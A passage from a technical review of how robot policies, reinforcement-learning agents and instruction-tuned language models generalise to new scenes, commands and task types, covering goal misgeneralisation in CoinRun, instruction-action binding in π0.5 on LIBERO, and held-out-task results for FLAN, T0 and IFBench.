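The rooms, furniture and objects were new, but the chores and robots were familiar. A robot can't succeed by replaying whole trajectories in a kitchen where the sink and dishes are in different places. However, it may have needed only to combine familiar short movements in a suitable order, guided by its cameras. The result is good evidence that the robot can recombine movements it has learned, but weaker evidence that it can pursue a goal flexibly.

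Three tests show how much a policy's performance in a new environment depends on what is new. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained π0.5 and other policies on 300 simulated tasks and tested them on new multi-step tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) used RoboLab, a benchmark with ten tasks such as stacking blocks in order and turning mugs upright. *MESA* (2026) put policies trained on real robots into a new simulator. The last two tests used versions of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot-arm recordings, but not on the test tasks.

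| Test of π0.5 | What was new | What was familiar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mock rooms, 2025 | room, furniture and objects | robots and kinds of chore | about as good as a model trained in the test rooms |
| RoboCasa365, March 2026 | multi-step tasks | type of simulation | 1.2% of tasks completed |
| RoboLab, September 2026 | tasks and scenes | single robot arm | 36% of trials completed |
| MESA, November 2026 | simulator and tasks | formats of camera images and actions | 1.77% of intermediate steps completed |

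These figures aren't directly comparable because the model versions and scoring rules differ. But the last two rows involve the same robot dataset and no training on the test tasks, and their results still differ widely. A policy's skill evidently varies from one new environment to another. *MESA* reports that adjusting the simulated arm's controller to match the real one made no observable difference. With scores this low, we also can't tell whether the images, the physics or the tasks caused the trouble.

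On RoboLab, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that controlled the arm directly, completed 49 of the 50 trials, while π0.5 completed 18. So impossible tasks don't explain most of π0.5's failures there. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested Astra on another benchmark, RoboDojo, where it averaged 22.48 per cent, about three points above the best publicly available robot policy. It led on tests of generalisation but did worse on tasks needing memory, precision or many steps. It succeeded 60 per cent of the time on one pushing task where no public policy exceeded 1 per cent, but never succeeded on another task where one public policy reached 90 per cent.

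The robot's body can be new as well. *RDT2* (2026) describes a model that learned movements from people using hand-held grippers, without any recordings of robots. It could do basic tasks on unfamiliar robots with new objects, scenes and instructions, although its success rate was, in the paper's words, "not high".

### When the skill survives but the goal is wrong

A policy can also fail while acting competently. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. This can happen when two goals required nearly the same behaviour in training but require different behaviour in the new environment.

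CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, is the standard example. The agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the right end" are the same task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers moved the coin to the middle after training. The agent typically ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

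In the CoinRun experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, behavioral cloning and the Decision Transformer both did well on new levels. But if the coin was in its usual place at the right end of the level, a policy that always headed right would have done just as well.

More varied training levels help only if they separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right end. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end, so nothing in them favoured one goal over the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* found that an agent trained with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could cope with coins anywhere.

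A second example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a maze with keys and chests. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys displayed in its inventory in the corner of the screen.

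*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal would earn noticeably less reward there. A maze with 10 keys and 3 chests is usually distinguishing, because an agent that pursues keys for their own sake puts off opening the chests while it collects all the keys. If the maze has 3 keys and 10 chests, the same agent soon has every key and opens chests anyway, so the level usually isn't distinguishing.

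These agents learned from reward and saw the game screen but received no stated goal, so none of them was an outcome-conditioned policy. π0.5 and the WebShop policies did receive a goal in words, and the Decision Transformers received or predicted a score.

Stating the goal wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. If every recording labelled "get the coin" also ended at the right end of the level, the label would fit both getting the coin and reaching the end. Commanding a high score would be equally ambiguous. Hindsight relabelling might not help either. If every recorded run moves steadily right, "go right" is correct for every goal that relabelling adds, and the policy never has to learn where to stop. A goal input does give researchers an extra test, since they can change the command without changing the scene.

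### How to tell the failures apart

A score of zero is compatible with lost skill, replay and a wrong goal. As with the locked door, telling them apart takes a case where they predict different behaviour. In a new CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, the predictions are:

| Explanation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| lost skill | fall into hazards or get stuck about as often as a random player |
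| replay | make jumps that suited an old level, even where the new level has no obstacle |
| wrong goal | clear the new obstacles, pass the coin and reach the end |
| intended goal | clear the new obstacles and take the coin |

Researchers should record how often the agent reaches the alternative goal as well as how often it reaches the intended one. If a policy fails to get the coin but reaches the end of the level far more often than random play would, it has kept much of its skill.

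Robot tests can help distinguish lost skill from trouble choosing a target by supplying part of the target. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) tested robots in unseen environments while a person specified where to make contact with the object. A policy that succeeds only with this help can still make the movement but has trouble choosing the target. If it fails even with the help, it has more likely lost the skill.

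An agent can make competent progress toward the wrong place without pursuing it. The CoinRun agent might have learned only to move right and jump over whatever is in front of it. A level where the route to the right-hand end first leads left would test this, because an agent with only that habit would get stuck. The key-collecting agent provides better evidence of pursuit, since it changed its route depending on where the keys were. But its attempts to collect the keys in its own inventory suggest that it was partly moving toward anything that looked like a key.

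## Do robots given verbal commands follow them or repeat demonstrations?

Robots that receive their goal in words can also act competently and still do the wrong thing. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe a simulated arm that received a command to put a plate on a cabinet. It put a bowl there instead, with a clean grasp, as its demonstrations had shown. (This is a different group from the one behind the Decision Transformer.)

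The arm ran a version of π0.5, the model that controlled robots doing familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. Most tests in this section change the command in a familiar scene, or move the objects without changing the command, so that the practised movement is no longer the right one.

### Two cues that identify the same task

Developers usually build a vision-language-action model by taking a model pretrained on images and text, training it on recordings from many robots, and then *fine-tuning* it, or training it further, on a small set of demonstrations of the tasks it will perform. During fine-tuning, the model still learns by imitation, using camera images, the arm's position and an instruction to predict the next short stretch of recorded movement.

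Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark on which a retrieval program did so well. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The instruction nearly always identifies the task. In every suite except Goal, so does the layout of the scene. Chen and colleagues express this with conditional entropy *H*, which measures how uncertain the task *T* remains once we know a cue:

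$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0 \qquad \text{and, outside Goal,} \qquad H(T \mid s) \approx 0$$

Here ℓ is the instruction and *s* is the scene. When both values are near zero, a policy can fit the demonstrations equally well by recognising the scene and ignoring the words, or by using the words and assuming the layout.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured how much three fine-tuned models depended on the words by removing the instructions.

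| Model | With instructions, all suites | Without, Spatial, Object and Long | Without, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 89% | 10% |
| π0 | 94% | 23% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 65% | 10% |

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy that always performed the same task there would succeed 10 per cent of the time. In the other suites, OpenVLA-OFT performed almost as well without instructions. π0's performance fell much more, but this could be partly because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input.

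### Missing objects and meaningless commands

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard LIBERO test reuses the training tasks and moves the objects by amounts too small to see. They made larger changes to tasks such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm still reached for where the dressing usually stood and grasped at nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

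Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect memorised action sequences. These examples show that a model can make the practised movement even when the object is missing or the command is meaningless. But when the dressing is missing, no movement can satisfy the command, and the demonstrations never showed a robot declining one, so the examples can't show how a model chooses between two tasks it could carry out.

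Another test combined two practised tasks in one command, putting a bowl on the stove and then turning the stove on. The model could do each task separately but consistently failed the combination. In a larger test on the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time after objects changed position, while π0 and an earlier model, OpenVLA, never succeeded.

Some of the other LIBERO-PRO scores are unreliable. Chen and colleagues report a fault in the released test code, which the benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged. In the tests with a reworded instruction or a new task, the code gave the model the original instruction but scored the robot on the new one. High scores for rewording therefore didn't show that a model understood paraphrases, and low scores for new tasks didn't show that it ignored commands. The fault didn't affect the position tests, which kept the original instruction.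 If the random letters passed through the same code, the model never received them, but Fang and colleagues' results from tests without instructions support the same conclusion.

### A new command in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives models 50 new commands that the robot could carry out in LIBERO scenes. Some name an object that had only been part of the background, some require several steps, and some involve objects that were absent from fine-tuning. For each run, the researchers recorded whether the robot completed the commanded task and whether it completed the task it had practised in that scene.

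| Model | Completed the commanded task | Completed the practised task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

These models mostly acted competently but did not do what they were told, so a success rate alone would have made them look incapable. On a more lenient measure, π0.5 touched the object named in the command in 31 per cent of runs.

Fang and colleagues then removed the practised object from 15 of the tasks and gave the same commands. π0.5's success rate rose from 24 to 54 per cent, so in many cases the model had the necessary skill but had gone for the wrong object. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer objects to choose from.

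The same problem appeared on a physical arm. π0.5 learned from 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. It reached for the middle cup in eight of ten runs when told to take the left one, and in seven of ten when told to take the right one. In another scene, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When told to put only the apple there, it often added the banana too, which looks very much like replay of a whole demonstration.

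### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

Chen and colleagues give the most detailed account of these failures. They compare two idealised policies. An *instruction-keyed* policy finds the training instruction most similar to the command and performs the movement that went with it. A *grounded* policy works out what the command refers to, finds it in the current scene and moves accordingly. In symbols,

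$$\pi_{\text{keyed}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid k(\ell)\big) \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{grounded}}(a \mid s,\ell) = \pi\big(a \mid g(s, r(\ell))\big)$$

where *k*(ℓ) is the closest training instruction, *r*(ℓ) is what the command refers to, and *g* locates it in the scene *s*. The instruction-keyed policy is a verbal version of the lookup policy in the six-room building.

Both policies fit the demonstrations if each instruction always goes with roughly the same movement. π0.5 learns by flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction from random noise to the recorded movement. With a squared error, the best prediction *v* is the average direction over all the training examples that match the network's inputs. If the instruction nearly determines the movement, this average barely depends on the scene:

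$$v(m, s, \ell) \approx v(m, k(\ell))$$

Here *m* is the mixture of noise and movement that the network receives at the current stage. Training therefore doesn't favour a policy that uses the scene to choose what to do. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change this. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data from 25 to 100 per cent of the original demonstrations, success with swapped objects or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks.

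A policy that follows commands will move differently from one that repeats demonstrations when a change to the scene or command requires a different movement. Chen and colleagues corrected the fault in the test code, then tested π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, which has a different design. The table shows results averaged across the four suites.

| Change | Is the practised movement still right? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
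|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 96% | 93% |
| reworded instruction | yes | 96% | 92% |
| different-looking object | usually | 87% | 77% |
| objects swap positions | no | 27% | 1% |
| new task in the instruction | no | 26% | 20% |

The changed tasks were possible to complete. In the Object suite, a scripted program with access to the objects' true positions completed 90 of 100 runs with a new task, while π0.5 succeeded in 11 per cent of runs.

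### What the robot did instead

To see what happens in these failures, Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on 381 targeted changes to scenes and instructions. A human annotator compared each run with the original task, the changed task and the other demonstrated tasks.

| Behaviour | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| performed the original task | 200 | 52% |
| performed another demonstrated task | 59 | 15% |
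| mixed pieces of different tasks | 5 | 1% |
| followed or nearly followed the changed requirement | 101 | 27% |
| made no coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

In total, 69 per cent of runs matched familiar behaviour. Chen and colleagues call this pattern *instruction-action binding*, because the instruction selects a familiar type of movement whether or not it suits the scene. On the same tests, 73 per cent of GR00T-N1.7's runs matched familiar behaviour and 14 per cent followed the change.

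A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the π0.5 runs. The two annotators agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether a run matched familiar behaviour, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement). They agreed 74 per cent of the time when choosing among all seven detailed labels, so the detailed labels are less reliable.

Chen and colleagues chose the changes to expose this problem, so the 69 per cent isn't a general failure rate. The 27 per cent may also overstate π0.5's flexibility. Most of those runs involved moving an object by 10 cm or rewording a description of its location, and the practised movement could still be right after either change. Of the 291 runs with other changes, 87 per cent matched familiar behaviour and only 10 per cent followed the change.

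The robot used its cameras to guide its movement even when it chose the wrong object. When the researchers swapped the named object with another and kept the instruction the same, the arm still reached for the object in the practised place in 25 of 30 runs. When they instead moved the named object by 10 cm, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. They then combined the two changes, swapping the objects and moving the one now in the practised place by 10 cm. In all nine runs, the arm reached for the wrong object and followed it to its new position.

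A robot that repeated fixed coordinates would have missed that object, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that even small displacements send the arm to its memorised location is too strong for π0.5. The model was still replaying in the broad sense, following a familiar trajectory with small local corrections, but it was more responsive than the diffusion policy that reproduced the nearest cup demonstration.

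Fang and colleagues attribute such failures to images overriding words, while Chen and colleagues find that words can select the wrong behaviour. Both explanations can be right if models rely on whichever cue identified the task in training. In the Goal suite, that cue is the instruction. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once, the robot performed another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs, which is hard to explain if the words had no effect. In the Spatial suite, the layout also identifies the task, and the robot kept to the original placement in all 30 runs with a new destination.

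Chen and colleagues also replaced π0.5's internal encoding of the scene and instruction with one from another task. The arm then ended closer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 controls. This suggests that the encoding influences where the arm goes, but no run completed the other task, so the experiment doesn't show that the encoding stores a whole trajectory.

### Scenes in which the same words need a different movement

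If narrow demonstrations cause the problem, an obvious remedy is to show the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. Chen and colleagues do this with *Equivariant Counterfactual Training*. For LIBERO, they:

1. mirror the positions of the objects in a demonstration, sometimes shifting them as well
2. transform the path of the gripper in the same way and have a controller follow it in the new scene
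3. keep the new recording only if the task succeeds
4. train on the original and its counterpart together in the same update, adding their ordinary imitation errors

The table separates the effect of the new demonstrations from the effect of training on them in pairs. The simulated results are averages over four suites and three training runs.

| Test | Original training | New demonstrations | New demonstrations in pairs |
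|---|---|---|---|
| simulation, swapped objects | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| simulation, new task | 21% | 30% | 28% |
| physical arm, familiar layout | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| physical arm, unseen positions | 3 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| physical arm, swapped cans | 4 of 20 | 12 of 14 | 20 of 20 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new demonstrations. Pairing helps less and doesn't help with new tasks in simulation, but it can be useful when the data already contain suitable scenes. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, pairing existing demonstrations raised the share of runs that completed five tasks in a row from 58 to 76 per cent, although each figure comes from a single training run.

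The physical test is especially informative because every model learned from 400 demonstrations, so the gain came from more varied layouts rather than more data. In the original training, people demonstrated each of four objects 100 times in one layout. In the alternatives, they demonstrated each object 25 times in each of four layouts. For the swapped cans, the researchers used separate models whose training left out the layout that matched the test.

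The new scenes also have to look different from the originals. In an early version for the Object suite, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, and success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent. The mirrored scenes required different movements, but the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the camera image, so the model was learning different responses to the same instruction with few visual cues to distinguish them. Left-right mirroring made the difference visible and kept success at 93 per cent. Adding a shift to the front-back mirror raised success to 97 per cent.

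However, visible differences weren't enough to solve the swap problem. These early models, each trained on only one suite, succeeded with swapped objects at most 12 per cent of the time for every kind of mirroring. The large gains in the Object suite appeared only in models trained on all four suites.

### New instructions for the same picture

Equivariant Counterfactual Training keeps the instruction and changes the scene, so the words alone no longer determine the movement. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds new instructions with different movements to the same camera image, so the robot can't tell what to do from the image alone.

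CAST uses a vision-language model to generate alternatives to what a robot did at certain moments in existing recordings. If the robot turned right into a hallway, for example, the model might output "go to the door on the left". The model also supplies a simple command such as "turn left", and a separate policy that reliably follows simple commands generates the new movement.

Glossop and colleagues argue that a policy will use an instruction only if it provides information about the action that the image doesn't. They measure this with mutual information *I*, and show that

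$$I(a;\ell \mid o) \;\ge\; H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid \ell, o)$$

where *o* is the image and *c* is the simple command that describes the action. If robots always turn right at a certain spot, both terms on the right are zero and the bound guarantees no useful information in the instruction. If they turn left and right equally often and the instruction always says which, the first term is one bit and the second is zero.

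Human judges rated only about 70 per cent of the generated instructions as correct, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. Even so, the method roughly doubled success rates for a wheeled robot following instructions and for a robot arm choosing among several objects. The additional instructions made little difference when the arm had no other plausible object to choose. This fits the argument, because the image was then enough to identify the task.

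### Strengthening the command at run time

*Counterfactual action guidance*, proposed by Fang and colleagues, needs no new demonstrations. It applies classifier-free guidance, familiar from diffusion planners, to the movements predicted with and without the instruction:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose a robot is told to take the cup on the left. Without the instruction, the model would move 10 cm right, toward the cup it practised taking. With the instruction, it would still move 4 cm right. If the guidance weight ω is 1.5, the combined movement is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm to the right. If ω is 3, it is 8 cm to the left. Too much guidance makes movements less accurate, so Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more on images.

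On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent when the same model made both predictions, and to 21.7 per cent when a separate network trained without instructions made one of them. Using the separate network also reduced how often the robot completed the practised task, from 61 to 36 per cent of runs. That drop is much larger than the gain in success, so many of the runs that stopped doing the practised task didn't complete the new one either.

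Fang and colleagues used the physical arm to compare guidance with more data. They varied the number of demonstrations for each of four new commands and ran each command ten times.

| Demonstrations of each new command | π0.5 | π0.5 with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Guidance helped at every level, but two demonstrations of each command helped more. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the model lacks. Guidance could also strengthen the mistake when the wording of a command triggers the wrong familiar task, as in the Goal suite.

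### Do the gains show flexible pursuit?

The improved policies don't simply memorise the test scenes. Chen and colleagues compared the swapped-object test layouts to those they had added to training and found no close matches. The physical arm also reached positions that no demonstration had used and picked the correct can after the cans changed places, so it must have used the scene to decide where to go.

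But the improvement depended on what varied across the added demonstrations. Chen and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on a π0.5 model trained with the new method. When a Spatial suite instruction named a new destination, the original model still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 runs, and the new model did so in 3. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the practised bowl. The training data had shown destinations in different places, but every Spatial instruction named the same black bowl, so the model could learn those tasks without using the word for the object.

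The wider coverage of the new demonstrations explains this selective improvement better than a general ability to follow commands, which should also have improved results when the command changed the object. Across all 381 tests, the new model followed the change in 48 per cent of runs, up from 27 per cent, but 47 per cent still matched familiar behaviour. The researchers also fine-tuned different parts of the network in the two models, so the new demonstrations may not account for the whole improvement.

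The tests of new positions don't require much flexibility either. A program that shifted recorded movements could pass many of them, as with the Bilinear Flow Policy. None of the tests blocked the usual way of reaching the goal, whereas the locked door in the six-room building does.

### Robots with broader training

These results mostly concern models fine-tuned on a few dozen tasks or fewer, and Chen and colleagues didn't test π0.5 without task-specific fine-tuning. A model trained on many more scenes might have less opportunity to rely on a single cue, though a large dataset doesn't guarantee this.

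*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in separate parts of the collection, recorded by different groups in different surroundings.

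Xing and colleagues argue that such a collection can behave like several narrow datasets. Suppose it has two equally large parts that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, while within each part every task is equally likely from every viewpoint. The strength of the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from zero to one, is then

$$\frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where *C* adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is zero and the link is perfect. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, *C* is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. Variety within each part therefore matters, as does overlap between the parts.

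*MESA* tests what happens when training scenes don't reveal the task. Each demonstration has its own layout and distracting objects, and each scene allows several plausible tasks. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on this data and measured how often it completed the right task, counting only runs in which it completed a task, right or wrong.

| Test | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| trained tasks in new scenes | 88% | 93% |
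| new combinations of familiar steps | 82% | 80% |
| unfamiliar kinds of object | 44% | 29% |

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model ignore its commands. On trained tasks, π0.5 failed in about a third of runs, but in most of those failures it completed no task rather than the wrong one. With unfamiliar kinds of object, however, it completed a wrong task more often than the right one. *APT* (2026) reports similar mistakes on a physical robot, where a fine-tuned π0.5 often confused unfamiliar objects with others of a similar colour, such as an eggplant and a grape. These mistakes may come from failing to connect a word with an object rather than from replaying a demonstration.

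GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose AI model with no fine-tuning on these tasks, controlled both robot arms through software commands. It completed 52 per cent of tasks involving unfamiliar objects, compared with 19 per cent for π0.5. On trained tasks, π0.5 completed 69 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 41 per cent. Recognising what a command refers to and carrying out the movement are partly separate abilities, and fine-tuning on demonstrations seems to help more with the movement.

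The best evidence that a broadly trained robot can follow commands that conflict with its demonstrations comes from π0.7. In its training data, robots clearing tables put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues told it to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin, and it did so much more successfully than earlier models. It also moved food from a microwave to a fridge, although the researchers had only collected demonstrations of moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

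Both tests change the required action, so replaying the usual task would fail. The separate movements, such as grasping a dish or opening a fridge, could still be familiar, so the results are clearer evidence of recombining familiar movements than of pursuing a goal flexibly. Success in the microwave task also depended on π0.7's separate image generator, which had learned from web images and videos as well as robot data, so some of the ability to reverse the task came from outside the robot policy.

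## Can instruction-tuned language models do types of task they were not tuned on?

π0.7 could reverse a practised chore partly because one of its components had learned from web data. Language models depend on such general data far more. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages and other documents. Instruction tuning comes afterwards. It uses the same imitation objective as the maze policies, with the instruction in place of the goal and the next piece of the correct response in place of the action.

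Some instruction-tuning examples resemble hindsight relabelling. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used film reviews labelled positive or negative to teach a model to recognise sentiment. They also reversed such tasks by asking the model to write a review.

Unlike a goal-conditioned control policy, an instruction-tuned language model may have learned a "new" type of task in pretraining. Counting doors is new to a maze policy trained only to reach rooms, but a language model tuned without any counting tasks has still seen plenty of counting in its pretraining text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) points out that many websites list trivia questions with their answers, which is exactly the data one would collect to teach question answering. Success on a task left out of tuning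 may therefore show only that tuning made an existing ability easier to elicit.

### Removing every inference question

Wei and colleagues tested for new types of task by sorting 62 datasets into 12 clusters and removing a whole cluster before tuning. One cluster was *natural language inference*, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Given "the dog is asleep", for example, it should answer that "the dog is awake" doesn't follow. To test a model on inference, they:

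1. removed every inference dataset from the tuning data
2. also removed the paraphrase cluster, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task
3. tuned a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters on the remaining clusters
4. asked it inference questions in up to ten different wordings and averaged the results

They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested and called the tuned models FLAN. The table gives accuracy on four inference datasets, with a model trained on each dataset for comparison.

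| Dataset | Guessing | Before tuning | FLAN | Trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50% | 73% | 78% | 93% |
| CB | 33% | 43% | 64% | 94% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33% | 39% | 47% | 44% |
| WNLI | 50% | 56% | 61% | 95% |

Tuning on other tasks helped with all four. But on RTE, the model was 23 points above guessing before tuning, and tuning added only five. The large gain on CB is less certain, because that test has just 56 questions and the score varied widely with the wording.

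Across all the clusters Wei and colleagues tested, FLAN beat GPT-3, an untuned model with 175 billion parameters, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model received examples. They used labelled questions to choose the wording that worked best for FLAN on each dataset, so FLAN did have some help from the new task.

Instructions added little where the task already resembled pretraining. On seven datasets that mostly involved finishing a sentence or paragraph, FLAN beat its untuned base on only three. Sanh and colleagues found that instructions could even lower performance. When choosing the best ending for a passage, their model scored 34 per cent with an instruction and 58 per cent without one.

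### T0 and the test it nearly failed

Sanh and colleagues' model, T0, has 11 billion parameters. When tuning it, they held out four types of task at once: working out what a pronoun refers to, identifying the sense of an ambiguous word, completing a sentence or story, and inference. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 test datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large.

T0 did much worse on a broader test. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types in *Super-NaturalInstructions* and held out 12 of those types. Each held-out task came with a written definition and two worked examples. The scores measure how closely a response's wording matches a reference answer, up to a maximum of 100.

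| Method | Score on 119 new English tasks |
|---|---|
| copy the answer from a worked example | 28.5 |
| T5, the untuned model behind T0 | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3 | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, a T5 tuned on the other categories | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

T0 scored only two points higher than its untuned base model and four points higher than a program that copied an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that their own instructions were too different in style from the shorter prompts T0 was trained on. Tk-Instruct started from the same base model and did far better, so the base model's abilities don't explain T0's low score.

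A further experiment supports this explanation. A smaller Tk-Instruct model, tuned only on pairs of worked examples, scored 49 when new tasks came with examples but 22 when they came with a definition. A model tuned only on definitions scored 45 with definitions and 36 with examples. Models tuned on both did well with either. So a model that has learned to do new tasks from one kind of command can't necessarily do them from another.

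Averages over many new tasks also hide large differences between tasks. In *InstructDial*, Gupta, Jiao and colleagues (2022) took a small model already tuned on general tasks and tuned it further on dialogue tasks, holding out six types. The table gives accuracy on five of those six.

| New dialogue task | Before dialogue tuning | After dialogue tuning | After training on the task too |
|---|---|---|---|
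| begin a reply with a given phrase | 4% | 56% | 84% |
| choose the most relevant reply | 22% | 67% | 91% |
| identify how two people are related | 6% | 18% | 63% |
| choose the answer to a question | 59% | 60% | 83% |
| check a reply against evidence | 34% | 36% | 77% |

Checking a reply against evidence has three possible answers, so 36 per cent is close to what guessing would score. The last column shows that the model could learn the task, but it hadn't learned it from tuning on other dialogue tasks.

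Success on a new type of task doesn't always show that the model used its instructions, because, as Gupta and colleagues warn, a model can infer the task from its input. They trained a version with task names in place of instructions, and it still began replies with the right phrase 50 per cent of the time, presumably because the phrase was in the input. The same version scored 23 per cent at choosing the most relevant of four replies, no better than guessing.

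### More kinds of task or more examples?

Early studies disagreed about how large a model has to be for instruction tuning to help with new types of task. Wei and colleagues found that tuning improved models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but made those of 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that learning the training tasks used up a small model's capacity. But Sanh and colleagues saw gains with only 3 billion parameters. They suggested the results might differ because their base model had first learned to fill in missing words and their prompts were more varied.

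Studies agreed more about the benefit of training on varied tasks. FLAN's average on three held-out clusters rose as the number of training clusters grew from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off, although adding sentiment analysis contributed almost nothing. Wang and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples per task separately. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised the score by a similar amount, up to the full 757. Extra examples stopped helping at about 64 per task, or roughly 48,000 in all. Game-playing policies also gained more from new levels than from more recordings of old ones.

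Tuning on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, while the larger T5-3B scored 48.4 after tuning on 128.

Varying the wording of each task had less consistent effects. Using ten wordings per dataset instead of one made little difference to FLAN. For T0, using an average of 5.7 instead of one raised the typical score on 8 of 11 test datasets. T0's wordings may have helped more because they came from 36 contributors, whom the researchers encouraged to be creative.

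Wording that identifies the task during training does affect performance on held-out tasks. When Wei and colleagues replaced the training instructions with the names of the task and dataset, the model's average score on four held-out task clusters fell from 55 to 47. With neither instructions nor names in training, it fell to 37. The model still did fairly well with names alone, perhaps because words like "translation" had appeared in its pretraining data.

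### Constraints that no training example used

Recent work mostly tests a narrower kind of novelty, in which the main task is familiar, such as writing a summary, but the user adds an unfamiliar constraint on the response. IFEval, a popular test, uses 25 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that developers had trained their models for those 25. They wrote 58 new kinds for their own test, IFBench, including making every *N*th word French and writing two statements for every question.

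Many leading models scored above 80 per cent on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. The new constraints in IFBench may also be harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

Training experiments separate the two better. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model whenever a program confirmed that its response met a constraint, so their results don't measure what imitation alone can do. Training on IFEval's constraints and 29 others raised one model's score from 81 to 92 per cent on IFEval and from 26 to 45 per cent on IFBench, whose constraints weren't in the training data. A larger and more varied set of training constraints helped.

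They also held out whole categories of constraint. Removing the length or keyword constraints from training lowered IFEval scores most, while removing those on capital letters or format had little effect. But before this training, the model already met 94 per cent of the format constraints and only 69 per cent of the length constraints, so the small loss for format may only mean that the model had little left to learn there.

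Language models, like robots, also did worse on numbers outside the training range. For example, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

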